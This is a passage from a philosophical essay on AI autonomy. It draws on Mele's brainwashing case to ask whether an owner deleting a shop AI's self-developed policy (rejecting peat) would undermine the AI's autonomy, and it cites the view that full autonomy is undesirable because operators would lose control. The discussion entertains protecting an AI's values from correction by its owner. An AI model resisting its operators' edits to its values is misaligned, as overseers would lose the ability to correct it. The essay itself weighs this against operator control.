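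In another of Mele's cases, brainwashers secretly give an easy-going professor the values of a workaholic colleague overnight. Mele thinks the professor isn't autonomous when she acts on those values the next day, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to judge and control her own values. The colleague, who developed the same values over many years, can act on them autonomously.

This suggests a difference between training a model and rewriting its persona file later. Before training, there is nobody whose judgement the developers could bypass. But if Rosa's account had come to reject peat for good reasons, and the owner deleted that policy overnight, that would be something like what the brainwashers did. Deleting the policy would make the account less autonomous, but merely being able to delete it wouldn't, just as we don't lose our autonomy because a surgeon could alter our brains.

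An owner who wanted Rosa's account to govern itself would therefore have to leave some of its decisions alone, including ones that cost the shop money. That might be reasonable for decisions about peat, but not for advice about foxgloves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy isn't a desirable goal for AI systems, because the operator would lose control. They make an exception only for systems that are reliably aligned and have very limited abilities and effects.
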